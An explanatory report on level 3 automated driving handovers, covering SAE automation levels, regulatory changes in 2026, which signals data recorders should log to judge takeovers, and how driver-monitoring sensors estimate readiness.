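# Recording how people use automated driving systems and judging driver handover

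## Automated driving levels and what happens in a handover

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is active. It steers, controls speed, and watches and responds to whatever is around the car. Some systems need no human help. Others work only on certain roads and in certain conditions, and a person in the car has to start driving again when those conditions end. A handover is this transfer, from the first warning until the person has the car under stable control.

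A handover can fail because the warning came too late, because the driver was asleep, or because the driver took the wheel in good time but steered badly. These failures look alike afterwards. To tell them apart, an investigator needs records of what the system was doing and signalling, where the driver was looking, and what the driver touched and when. Regulators and researchers are still deciding which of these records a car should keep.

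### Who drives at each level

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE, a standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which the industry calls J3016, defines six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation, and at level 1 the car helps with steering or speed but not both. The other four levels divide the work as follows.

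| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system, in support of the driver | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The system, under defined conditions | The system | A person, after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | The system, under defined conditions | The system | The system |
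| 5 | The system, wherever a human could drive | The system | The system |

The key boundary for handovers is between levels 2 and 3. Under the UN rules on driver control assistance systems, which belong to level 2, the driver remains responsible for control throughout. A level 2 system can therefore stop working at any moment without, in principle, changing the driver's role. At level 3, the system monitors the road and the person may look away, but as the fallback user they must be able to take over on request. A person in a level 4 car may also take over, but safety no longer depends on it. Each level 3 or 4 system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed it for.

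A level describes the feature in use, not the car. The same car may be at level 3 in a motorway jam and at level 2 ten minutes later, so the model name and options list don't show who was driving at a given moment. The levels also describe a person's role, whether or not the person performs it. In SAE's own example, a driver using adaptive cruise control who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a person asleep in a level 3 car is still the fallback user. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a Virginia Tech review by Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), drew on studies that had documented people sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence. A level 3 car therefore needs some measure of driver availability, which is the system's estimate of whether the person is present, awake and able to respond.

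### What the September 2026 revision changed

The current edition of SAE J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions*, replaced the 2021 edition. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises papers on vehicle regulation, lists the changes from a presentation on the revision. SAE rewrote the short level descriptors to make the roles of system and driver clearer. At level 3, the signal to the person is now an "alert" to perform the driving task, and level 4 now has a weaker signal, a "recommendation". The level 3 signal is also known as a takeover request, or a "transition demand" in UN Regulation 157, the existing international rule for level 3 lane-keeping systems.

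SAE also changed its term for the state in which a car ends up when it cannot complete its trip, from "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition". The British standards body BSI had already weakened its definition of the old term. In January 2020 BSI defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June the second version of its *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defined it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. "Mitigated" is the better word because a car standing in a motorway lane is stable and stopped but not at minimal risk.

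Four further terms are new entries: activation, deactivation, engagement and disengagement. People have often used the last three as loose synonyms for switching on or off, which is too imprecise for a handover record. SAE applies "engaged" to features at every level, down to level 1 cruise control, so a count of disengagements may include events in which no automated driving system was involved. A handover record needs a narrower event, deactivation, which is the logged change from system driving to human driving. Activation is the start of the system's driving. Deactivation may not coincide with the driver's first input, and the gap between the two can matter a good deal when a crash follows.

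Older terms will remain in use for some time. Summaries of China's new standard still use "minimum risk condition", so anyone comparing records across countries has to translate between terms.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose a level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads. The system works only on motorways, and the motorway is about to end.

The system first detects that it is nearing a limit. In this example, the map gives minutes of notice. Roadworks or a sudden downpour may give much less, and a failed sensor may give none. An instruction from a person can also be a limit. A British proposal for UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would allow a system with a fallback user to respond to instructions from police and other road-safety agents by transferring control to that user.

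Next the system issues the takeover request, usually a mixture of light, sound and vibration. This starts the time budget, which is the time the person has to act. Hua and colleagues give the minimum under Regulation 157 as ten seconds, though they found no universally accepted threshold for a safe takeover time. The UN first limited these systems to 60 km/h, at which a car travels about 167 metres in ten seconds. The limit is now 130 km/h, at which a car travels about 361 metres in the same time.

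A camera can detect fairly easily that a driver who was reading has looked up after a takeover request. The driver still has to find the surrounding cars, judge their speeds and work out why the request came. Researchers call the result situation awareness, which Hua and colleagues define as an updated and meaningful understanding of events in the surroundings. They treat it both as a measure of takeover performance and as an explanation for failed takeovers. No sensor measures it directly, so researchers have to infer it from the driver's gaze, actions or answers to later questions.

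The driver then acts, perhaps by gripping the wheel or braking. Takeover time runs from the request to a first action, which must always be specified because drivers may put their hands on the wheel well before they steer. The system releases control and logs the deactivation. Depending on the design, this may happen at the first firm input or only after the system confirms that the driver is ready.

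The last stage of a handover lasts until the driver's control is steady, since a person who has just resumed driving may drift in the lane or brake harder than the traffic calls for. One common check on this stage is time to collision, the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 50 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of five seconds. After the automated system disengages, the car may fall back to level 2 assistance and keep helping with the steering. A person who mistakes that help for automated driving is then not supervising the car. The UN working group on automated driving lists such transitions from automated to assisted driving, along with deactivation itself, among the items to amend or improve.

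### When nobody responds

If the fallback user does nothing, a level 3 system has to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard for level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, requires the system to be capable of changing lanes during this manoeuvre and to aim for a safe stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. If a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach, the system must at least stop within its lane. It must also switch on the hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate it until someone has restarted the powertrain. The fallback user may intervene at any point during the manoeuvre, so someone who does not respond in the first ten seconds may still take over after twenty.

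UN guidance is looser. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft text in which the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, whether in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. In April 2026, experts in the working group recommended leaving the explanation out for the time being because they thought the group had not fully explored how the fallback differs between ADSF-1 features, which rely on a fallback user, and ADSF-2 features, which do not. In a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE held that both types must aim to stop in a safe location once they leave their operational design domain.

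The record entry "the car stopped safely" is too coarse, because a stop on the shoulder and a stop in a live lane can both count as a completed fallback but carry very different risks for the people inside.

### What sets a handover off

The motorway example was a system-initiated handover, since the request came first. In a user-initiated handover, the person decides to drive and presses the off switch. An override is a driver input on the steering, brake or accelerator that takes control without the off switch. It may be deliberate, as when the person has seen debris ahead and does not trust the system to avoid it, or accidental, as when a knee presses against the wheel.

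These labels mix what prompted the handover with which control the person used. For example, someone who responds to a takeover request by turning the wheel is making an override input during a system-initiated handover. Recording the prompt and the control in separate fields avoids this confusion. Takeover time is measured from the request, so it can't be calculated for handovers without one, and an average across all three kinds means very little.

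Under SAE's descriptor for level 3, the person must respond to an alert "or evident vehicle malfunction", which would include something like a burst tyre. The fallback user is then supposed to take over without a request, and in a simple log the event would look the same as an override on a whim. The regulatory wording is also unsettled, as one proposal for Regulation 157 would replace "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary.

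### Why crash data are not enough

Police reports, insurance claims and national crash databases seldom establish whether a system or a person was driving in the half-minute before a collision. They leave out cases where a person missed a takeover request and then recovered. They also don't count handovers, so they can't be used to work out how often a handover is followed by a crash. Hua and colleagues concluded in 2025 that little was known about the real-world safety of level 3 systems or their part in collisions. Even a record designed for crashes can begin too late. A May 2026 proposal for the UN's draft global regulation, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets a window for visual images of seven seconds before and after an event. If a car hits something just as a ten-second time budget expires, the images start three seconds after the takeover request and don't show what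 the person was doing when it sounded.

Evidence about handovers therefore comes from four different places. The event data recorder is the crash recorder, which stores a few seconds of vehicle data around an impact; it is good on speed and braking and was never meant to explain a handover. The data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD, is a record, on board or off, of who was driving and of key events such as requests and deactivations. It can establish that control passed at a certain moment, though not whether the person had understood the road by then. (The law on both recorders differs from country to country.)

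Fleet telemetry is the data that cars send back to their manufacturer. It can cover large numbers of uneventful handovers, so it is the natural basis for in-service monitoring, in which a manufacturer continually collects and reports safety data from vehicles on the road. However, the manufacturer chooses the signals and holds the data. Research instrumentation consists of the cameras, eye trackers and extra sensors that researchers fit to simulators, test vehicles or volunteers' own cars. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers leave this equipment in place for months while people drive as they normally would, without instructions. Research instrumentation gives by far the most detailed record of the driver, but it covers comparatively few people.

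### Level 3 cars at the end of 2026

Level 3 remains rare. In August 2025, Hua and colleagues counted three companies that had brought it to market. Honda was first, in Japan in 2021, with a traffic-jam system in the Legend. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 and later in the United States, and BMW in Germany in 2024 with the 7 Series. Carmakers can drop an option at any model change, so the count does not show what a buyer can order in December 2026.

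The main event in Europe in 2026 was a UN forum's approval of the first global rules for automated driving systems, which UN News reported in June in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules cover systems that rely on a fallback user as well as driverless vehicles. The part that would become binding, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a notification from the UN (2026) dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so the earliest it could be adopted is the end of January 2027.

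When Hua and colleagues wrote, the United States had no federal regulation for these systems, and states decided whether to approve them. Mercedes had approval in California and Nevada for two models, in heavy highway traffic at up to 40 mph. Walford reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) that General Motors will introduce its eyes-off system in a revised Cadillac Escalade IQ for model year 2028, then extend it to large petrol SUVs and pickups. The company gave no date for the extension.

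Level 3 began in Japan, but the country's carmakers now plan to sell "Level 2++" cars from fiscal 2027, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan*. News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028* gives 2028 as the date for Toyota's version, which will let drivers take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads. SAE has no Level 2++. Toyota's system is driver assistance, and the person remains the driver even when there is little to do.

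China has the most activity, nearly all of it testing. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), GB 44721 requires level 3 cars to be able to monitor the driver's readiness to take over, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Volkswagen obtained a permit in October 2026 to test level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, stressed that the permit does not allow the company to sell these cars, though it does cover large-scale collection of driving data in the city. On 2 December BYD announced a permit to test a fleet of Denza N9 SUVs at up to 120 km/h. One of its senior vice presidents had said in October that commercial deployment could come in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving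 tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

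## Choosing the events and signals to record

The list of signals to record during a handover should include those an investigator needs to determine who was driving, whether the request to take over came in time, whether the person noticed it, whether they were ready to drive, what they did, and whether their response dealt with the hazard. A carmaker could record hundreds of signals, but most would never matter.

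Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021), in *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, set out 155 main questions for developers designing such systems and asked them to document what they decided. The code came from L3Pilot, an EU-funded project that tested automated cars on European roads. It distinguishes between cases where the system issued no takeover request, one that the driver noted, or one that the driver missed, and in each case whether the driver reacted. This distinction also matters for recording, because a log that holds only requests and deactivations would look the same for a driver who slept through the request and a driver who heard it and froze.

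### An example log

In the invented log below, a level 3 car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) issues a takeover request because something is blocking its lane 250 metres ahead.

| Time after request | Event | Distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Takeover request | 250 m |
| 0.9 s | Driver's gaze on the road | 227.5 m |
| 2.1 s | Hands on the wheel | 197.5 m |
| 3.4 s | Steering input | 165 m |
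| 3.6 s | Deactivation | 160 m |
| 5.0 s | Braking begins, at 3 m/s² | 125 m |

The distances are based on the car holding its speed until braking began. Stopping from 25 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 25² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 104 metres, so the car stops about 21 metres short of the obstacle, 13.3 seconds after the request. If equally hard braking had begun one second later, the car would have hit the obstacle at 5 m/s.

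This account of an apparently successful handover has gaps. There is no accelerator signal, so the constant speed between 3.6 and 5.0 seconds is a guess. With both pedals released, the car might have slowed at 1 m/s² and stopped 33 metres short instead of 21. It is also unclear whether the driver braked, since automatic braking could have produced the same deceleration while the driver's foot was on the floor. The steering input may have been the start of an abandoned lane change or just a hand landing heavily on the wheel.

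### Signals for each question

The table lists signals that would close such gaps. The sampling rates, in samples per second (Hz), are working values for judging a handover, not legal requirements.

| Question | Signals | Rate | Undecidable without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was driving? | System mode; cause of deactivation; the system's steering and braking commands | Mode at every change; commands 10 Hz | Whether a movement came from the system or the person |
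| Was the request timely and perceived? | Reason for the request; time the system detected the problem; type and stage of each warning; gaze | Events at every change; gaze 30 Hz | Whether the system was late or the driver was slow |
| Was the person ready? | Gaze; driver availability; hands; seat position; belt; non-driving activity | Gaze 30 Hz; hands 10 Hz; the rest at every change | Whether the person was asleep, busy or out of position |
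| What did they do? | Both pedals; steering angle and torque; off switch | Pedals 10 Hz; steering 50 Hz; switch at every change | Whether an override was deliberate |
| Did it resolve the hazard? | Speed; acceleration; lane position; surrounding objects; images of the road | 10 Hz; images 4 Hz | Whether the driver chose well or was lucky |

The sampling rate limits how accurately a recording can time an event. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a specification that the British research company TRL published for the UK government, recommends recording steering and braking demand at 2 Hz or more. At 2 Hz, an action can go unrecorded for up to half a second, in which the example car travels 12.5 metres. The steering input at 3.4 seconds would first appear in the sample at 3.5, and the deactivation at 3.6 would first appear in the sample at 4.0, so a gap of 0.2 seconds would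 look like 0.5. The delay matters less for the low-speed automated vehicles that the specification covers, which never exceed 20 mph and so travel at most about 4.5 metres in half a second. At 10 Hz, the example car would travel up to 2.5 metres before an action was recorded.

The recorder doesn't need to sample mode changes, warnings and belt status at a fixed rate, because it can store the time of each change. Chapman offers this as an alternative for system status and overrides, and notes that commercial telematics and aircraft recorders already work this way.

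#### Who was driving

The record of system mode should separate "who was requested to drive" from "who was actually driving", as one definition of a DSSAD in Law Insider's *Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) definition* does. From 0 to 3.6 seconds in the example, the two differ because the system has asked the person to drive but has not yet deactivated. A single field marked "driver" or "system" would hide that interval, which is most of what an investigator wants to see. The mode field also needs a value for any level 2 assistance that stays on after the system deactivates.

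Even a correctly recorded mode doesn't show whether the system or the driver made a particular steering movement, because both can turn the wheel. Steering angle shows only how far the wheel turned. Steering torque, the twisting force that the driver applies, helps to tell them apart. If the wheel turned three degrees with a matching command from the system and no driver torque, the system almost certainly turned it.

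#### Whether the request was timely and perceived

Suppose the system in the example had detected the obstacle from 350 metres away, four seconds before the request. The driver's behaviour would be the same, but the system would have wasted more than a quarter of the available time. The log should therefore record both when the system detected the obstacle and when it made the request. It should also record the reason for the request, because a four-second delay would be hard to defend for an obstacle but unremarkable for the end of a motorway several kilometres away.

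A request is often a sequence of warnings. The UK Department for Transport's *Driving mode transition information relative to collision investigation* (2026) describes a crash that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The first alert lasted five seconds and the second eight, and the third added an instruction to put hands on the wheel. A response time measured from the first alert would be 13 seconds longer than one measured from the third, so each stage needs its own start time. Each stage also needs a note of whether it used light, sound or vibration, because a driver looking down at a book may miss a purely visual alert.

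No signal directly shows that a driver perceived a takeover request. A glance at the road 0.9 seconds after the request is good evidence, unless the driver was already glancing up every few seconds. Telling a reaction from a habit requires gaze data from before the request, and half a minute would give a reasonable baseline.

#### Whether the person was ready

A level 3 system already estimates driver availability, and storing that estimate is cheap. The estimate can also be wrong. If the log contains only "available", an investigator can't tell an alert driver from a sleeping one whom the system misclassified, so some of the underlying signals have to go in too. (How well gaze and drowsiness measures work is a separate matter.)

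Seat position and belt status can settle some cases outright, even though they seem minor compared with eye tracking. A driver who has reclined the seat may see a hazard at once but still be slow to reach the brake. An unfastened belt can be the first sign that the driver has left the seat, but the belt signal will look normal if the belt is fastened across an empty seat.

Non-driving activity is harder to record. The car can log that its own screen was showing a film, but using a phone or reading a paperback produces no signal on the vehicle's network. Detecting those activities takes a cabin camera, which could store images or only a label such as "object in hand". Storing only the label is less intrusive, but the investigator then has to rely on the software that assigned it.

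#### What the person did and whether it worked

Pedal and steering signals need a sampling rate high enough to show the shape of an action. A knee that knocks the wheel may produce a spike of torque lasting a tenth of a second, which a 10 Hz recorder would sample once or miss. A 50 Hz recorder would sample it about five times, enough to distinguish it from a steady turn into the next lane. The brake pedal needs its own signal because deceleration alone doesn't show whether the driver or the automated system braked.

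Whether the action was appropriate depends on the road scene. Braking at 3 m/s² is sensible on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry close behind, so the log has to include traffic behind the car and in the next lane. Chapman recommended recording the positions of nearby objects ten times a second, out to 50 metres. A car takes more than five seconds to travel that far at 20 mph (about 9 m/s), but only two seconds at 25 m/s. At the higher speed, the obstacle in the example would enter the record only as the car was coming to a halt, so a motorway system needs a much longer recording range.

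An object list also contains only what the system detected. If the system's sensors missed a motorcycle, the list shows an empty lane, and an investigator relying on it would conclude that a lane change had been safe. Images provide a partly independent check, which is the best reason for storing them despite their size.

### Putting the signals on one clock

The driver camera, the brake controller and the automated driving computer may each have a separate clock. In the example, a camera clock running one second slow would record the driver's glance at the road at −0.1 seconds, before the request, so the driver would seem to have noticed the hazard unaided. A camera clock running 1.5 seconds fast would record the same glance at 2.4 seconds, after the hands reached the wheel. Neither error would be visible in the log, because both orders of events are plausible.

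Processing delay causes the same problem even when the clocks agree. A gaze estimate becomes available only after software has analysed the image, so a recorder that stamps it on arrival makes the driver seem slower to respond than they were. The recorder should store the time at which the sensor took the measurement. It should also store the estimated clock error, so that nobody draws conclusions from a gap of 0.2 seconds when the clocks agree only to within 0.3 seconds. Linking the log to satellite time lets an investigator match it with phone records or roadside camera footage.

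### When deactivation begins and ends

A takeover time is the difference between two timestamps, so the definitions of the two events partly determine the result. A technical report on driver performance (ISO, 2020) classifies measures by the phase of the transition they address, but this classification can be used only if the log marks where the phases begin. The UN rules do not yet clearly mark these points. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, proposed amendments to UN Regulation 185 and to the parallel global regulation, GTR 26. According to the summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments cover the start of deactivation, its end and the transfer of control in between. They would change a regulation that is not yet in force.

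The sponsors argue that the existing text doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated deactivation procedure begins. They propose stating that an advance notice telling the fallback user to prepare does not start the procedure. Suppose the example car had shown such a notice six seconds before the request. The driver, who steered 3.4 seconds after the request, would have steered 9.4 seconds after the notice. The sponsors' rule is sensible, since otherwise an early notice would use up the time the person has to respond. But it also means that cars with long notices will show shorter takeover times, because their drivers have had longer to prepare. The log therefore needs a separate entry for the notice.

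#### When the driver counts as engaged

Before giving up control, the system has to establish that the person is "suitably engaged". The sponsors would no longer require the person to touch the steering wheel, only to be physically positioned to operate the controls. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they would also let the person's gaze move between several areas relevant to driving and require an appropriate response to the transition.

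In the example, the driver meets a test of gaze and wheel contact at 2.1 seconds. Under the proposed test, the driver is engaged at 3.4 seconds if the steering input counts as an appropriate response, or at 5.0 seconds if only braking does. In the second case, the system deactivated 1.4 seconds too early. A log with one entry for "gaze on road" would not be enough to apply the proposed test, because it doesn't show whether the driver checked the mirrors as well as the lane ahead.

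#### When control is blended

The example log records deactivation as a single moment, but under the proposal the system would gradually reduce its control as the person took over, keeping the car safe until the procedure was complete. It could increase its control again if the car began to respond unsafely.

Suppose the system had faded out its steering and braking between 3.4 and 5.4 seconds. A recorder that logs the end of the procedure would put deactivation at 5.4 seconds instead of 3.6. The braking at 5.0 seconds would then fall within the period of shared control, even though the driver had done the same thing. Gradual transfer is probably safer than a sudden release, but it makes the record harder to interpret. The log therefore needs to include the start and end of the fade, the system's share of steering and of speed control throughout, and any moment when the system took control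 back.

#### When the procedure is cut short

If the available time runs out and the person is not suitably engaged, the sponsors would require the system to end the procedure and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. If the person had started the procedure, the system could instead go back to driving as before. Either way, it would have to tell the person promptly that the procedure had ended and why.

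The choice of which event to record affects any count of handovers. Of 100 attempts, for example, 90 might end with a person driving, six with a stopped car and four with the system still driving. A log of completed deactivations would contain only the 90 successes, while a log of procedures started would contain all 100 attempts. Manufacturers could honestly report either number, and the difference would be large enough to change a comparison between two cars.

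Two further proposals have the same effect. Under the first, a feature that does not rely on a fallback user would start the deactivation procedure only if it could assess the person as available. Someone might press the off switch and get no handover, so the log should include both the press and the refusal. Under the second, the system would go straight to a fallback, without starting deactivation, when too little time remains for a transition. If the obstacle in the example had appeared 100 metres ahead, four seconds away, there might be no takeover to time. The most urgent cases would then drop out of the takeover statistics, and average performance would look better even if no driver had improved.

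### SAE J3197 and IEEE 1616.1

Two voluntary standards list what to record for automation levels 3 to 5, and their choices are nearly opposite. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), known as J3197, adds data about the automated system to the conventional crash record. *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023), published by the engineering association IEEE as IEEE 1616.1, defines a recorder of "timestamped flags", which are short entries marking events.

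| | SAE J3197 | IEEE 1616.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts recording at | A crash or similar event | Each listed event |
| Main content | The system's commands, location and annotated images | Activation, deactivation, overrides, emergency manoeuvres, malfunctions, collisions |
| Timing | 5 s before the event; impact and rollover data for up to 250 ms after | Date and time of each event, at least to the second |
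| Main weakness for handovers | Little on who was driving | Little on how the person drove |

J3197 covers the road scene well. According to Chapman, it calls for four images a second, marked with traffic-light status and the movement of any objects the system has identified. Chapman criticizes it for having no indicator of activation, deactivation or transition other than a passenger's emergency stop, because levels 3 and 4 particularly need such indicators. Chapman also considers its triggers too insensitive. One is a change in forward speed of 0.5 mph within 20 milliseconds, or about 1.13 g, but Chapman prefers 0.5 g for low-speed vehicles.

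SAE International defends the five-second window by saying that no facts show a longer one would change any crash analysis. That may have been reasonable in 2021 for reconstructing an impact, but five seconds is too short for judging handovers. If nobody had braked in the example, the car would have hit the obstacle at ten seconds, and the record would have begun at five, missing the request, the glance, the hands, the steering and the deactivation. In the crash described by DfT, the first two alerts alone took 13 seconds.

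The IEEE recorder would preserve much more of the sequence. According to *Crash Tracker*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, each entry gives at least the event, its cause and its time to the second. The recorder logs when the driver overrides the system and when the system overrides the driver, so each override entry needs to show which one overrode the other. Whole seconds are too coarse to put closely spaced events in order. A recorder that drops the decimals would enter both the steering input at 3.4 seconds and the deactivation at 3.6 as second 3. Without a reliable cause field, nobody could tell whether the driver's steering ended the automated driving or the system deactivated first and the driver then took the wheel.

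A car could use both, and an investigator would want it to, because the flags would show when control passed and the J3197 data would show what happened on the road in the last few seconds. But neither the J3197 elements that Chapman lists nor the events in *Crash Tracker* cover the driver's eyes and hands.

### The case for TRL's short list

TRL returned to the problem three years after Chapman's specification, this time for automated driving in general. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe a minimum dataset for the DSSAD that the UK submitted to the UN working group on recorders. They listed the data available in an automated vehicle, then worked with collision investigators to divide them into "must haves" and "nice to haves". They drafted a specification for each priority item, weighing the item's value against the burden on manufacturers, and checked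 existing standards to confirm that cars could supply it. They also wrote plausible incident scenarios to show why each item was necessary.

The dataset consists of time-stamped flags for events such as a takeover request or a collision, and a more detailed recording of the car's operation over time, which starts when a triggering event occurs. Chen and Hynd's framework for analysing these data is used to find inconsistencies between the system's intended actions, its actual actions and the manufacturer's safety claims. Such comparisons help locate a fault. If the system detected the obstacle and commanded no braking, the problem lies in its decisions. The brakes or the road surface are more likely causes if it commanded braking and the car barely slowed.

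The final list describes the system in far more detail than the person. Most of the flags record whether the system was driving, had failed, had begun an emergency manoeuvre or had started a fallback. The person appears mainly through the takeover request and any action the system took to prevent a takeover it had assessed as unsafe. Chen and Hynd do include the vehicle operator's status and control inputs among the things a DSSAD records, but the framework is built around the system's performance.

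A short list of signals can serve the dataset's purpose, which is to show whether the system behaved as its manufacturer said it would and who was responsible. In Great Britain, if the system was in control at the time of an incident, the company authorised to answer for it is liable, not the person in the driving seat. A mode flag therefore provides much of the evidence needed to establish liability. A short list is also easier to require of every manufacturer, and outsiders can learn to read it. The Allianz Center for Technology, writing from the insurer's side, wanted recorders to allow an impartial investigation within a reasonable time, which favours a few dependable signals over a large proprietary archive.

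The weakness becomes clear when investigators use the list to explain a failed handover. If the warning came too late, the flags and the detailed recording should show it. If the driver was asleep, the data show a request and no response, but they would show the same for a driver who was awake and confused. If the driver took over and steered badly, data on the car's movement show the swerve, but only the driver's own inputs can establish who caused it. The list is therefore much more useful for judging the system's performance than for explaining what the driver did, and at level 3 the safety of the design depends on both the system and the driver.

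The length of the detailed recording matters too. Suppose the car in the example stops safely at 13.3 seconds and a lorry runs into it at 14. A recording of the ten seconds before the collision would begin four seconds after the request, just after the deactivation. Flags would preserve the request and the deactivation, but not how the driver took over. Road images, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as mandatory in the draft UN regulation, would reach back only seven seconds. Chapman's earlier specification kept system status and overrides for 30 seconds on either side of the trigger, which would have covered the whole sequence. However, it kept steering and braking for only the last five seconds before the trigger.

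Driver signals need so little storage that space is no reason to leave them out. Ten signals of two bytes each, sampled ten times a second for 40 seconds, take up 8,000 bytes, far less than a typical photograph. The main difficulties are proving that the signals are accurate, agreeing on their format and protecting the driver's privacy. These difficulties are modest for pedal positions, steering torque and the availability estimate, which a level 3 car needs in order to operate, but much greater for cabin video.

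The imbalance may come partly from the standards' origins. J3197 justifies recording its data on the grounds that there is no human driver to describe the collision. Chapman wrote for low-speed automated vehicles, and an earlier best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2020), covers vehicles built to be driven only by an automated system. A list for a car without a driver does not need to include gaze or whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. For level 3, the sensible minimum is TRL's list plus the availability estimate, hands on the wheel, steering torque and both pedals, all kept from at least 30 seconds before the trigger.

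## Measuring whether the driver is ready to take over

A level 3 car may log the driver only as "available" or "unavailable", but its software infers this from several sensors, none of which measures readiness. A seat sensor registers weight, a steering sensor registers twisting force, and a camera records the angle of the driver's head and how far their eyes are open. To judge a handover, an investigator has to know how the software derived the driver's status from those readings.

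Readiness has at least five parts. The person has to be in the driver's seat (presence) and awake (wakefulness). They have to look where a driver needs to look (gaze) and sit where they can work the wheel and pedals (physical position). They also have to know what the surrounding traffic is doing and how to respond (understanding). Sensors can observe presence, wakefulness, gaze and position more or less directly, but the software has to infer understanding.

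Gaze alone doesn't show whether a driver is ready to take over. At level 3, drivers are allowed to watch a film, and they may be awake and upright in the driver's seat while doing so. A driver who has just woken in a reclined seat may be looking at the road, but alarmed and unable to reach the brake.

The standards body ISO has a specification for level 2 cars that divides readiness differently, into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025). Intention is a useful addition because a driver who is able to take over may still decide to finish an email first. The specification provides a common vocabulary but sets no technical requirements for monitoring systems.

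### The sensors and how they fail

| Sensor | What the software infers | Typical failure | Values worth storing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat pressure, belt switch | Presence | A heavy bag registers as a person | Time of each change |
| Seat rail and backrest position | Physical position | The seat is upright but the driver is sitting cross-legged | Position at the request and at each change |
| Steering torque | Hands on the wheel | A light grip produces almost no torque | Torque itself |
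| Capacitive wheel rim | Hands on the wheel | A thick glove hides a hand; a knee resembles one | Which parts of the rim registered touch |
| Infrared camera, head | Rough direction of attention | The face is turned away or out of the frame | Head angles, confidence |
| Infrared camera, eyes | Gaze and wakefulness | Sunglasses, reflections, lowered eyelids | Gaze angles, eyelid opening, confidence |

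Two kinds of sensor detect hands on the steering wheel. A torque sensor measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. On a straight road, a driver with both hands resting on the rim may apply so little torque that the software detects no hands. A weight hung on one side of the rim can also fool the sensor, because it produces a steady torque with nobody holding the wheel. A capacitive sensor is a conductive layer in the rim whose electrical properties change when skin comes close. It detects a light touch but can't distinguish a fingertip from a firm grip. Touch on both sides of the rim combined with small, varying torque is much better evidence that the driver is in control than either signal alone.

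Most of the other measurements come from the camera. Its lamps light the face with near-infrared light, which people can't see, so it works at night without dazzling anyone. Software then finds fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth and computes which way the head is facing. To estimate gaze, it also locates the pupils and often the small reflections of the lamps on the eyes.

Sunglasses are the best-known problem, but many dark lenses let near-infrared light through, so the camera can see eyes that a passenger could not. If the lenses block it, the system has only the head angle to go on, and a driver can read a phone in their lap while barely moving their head. Posture also causes errors. A driver who slumps or reclines may drop out of the picture, and one who looks down at a book lowers their upper eyelids, which can resemble drowsiness. In all these cases, the log should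 distinguish "eyes closed" from "eyes not visible". A recorder that fills the gap with the last good value will show an alert driver for as long as the camera cannot see the eyes.

Small errors in gaze angle also matter more outside the car than inside it. An error of five degrees is harmless when the software only has to distinguish the road from a central screen about 30 degrees away. At 50 metres, the same error moves the estimated gaze point by about 4.4 metres, which is more than the width of a typical motorway lane. The same camera could show that the driver looked up, but not whether they looked at the stopped lorry or at the empty lane next to it.

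#### Raw and derived values

The usual measure of drowsiness is the share of a period, often a minute, during which the eyelids are at least 80% closed. An alert driver who blinks 15 times a minute for 0.2 seconds each has their eyes closed for three seconds in total, or 5% of the minute. A driver who hardly blinks and then nods off for three seconds also scores 5%, and at 130 km/h their car covers 108 metres in that time. The percentage alone can't distinguish the two drivers, but the eyelid measurements used to calculate it can.

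Derived values also depend on the software version. If an update changes the threshold for "drowsy", identical drivers will get different labels before and after it. An investigator who has the underlying angles and eyelid openings can recompute the label. These numbers take up little space and are far less intrusive than cabin video, but checking whether the software measured the face correctly requires at least a few images.

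### Eyes on the road without attention

The European Commission distinguishes between visual, manual and cognitive distraction. Manual distraction means taking a hand off the controls for something unrelated to safe driving, and cognitive distraction means thinking about another task. Cameras and wheel sensors are suited to detecting visual and manual distraction. But according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, no technology can determine whether someone's mind is on driving. A monitor can only check whether the driver's gaze, head posture and hands are consistent with attention to driving.

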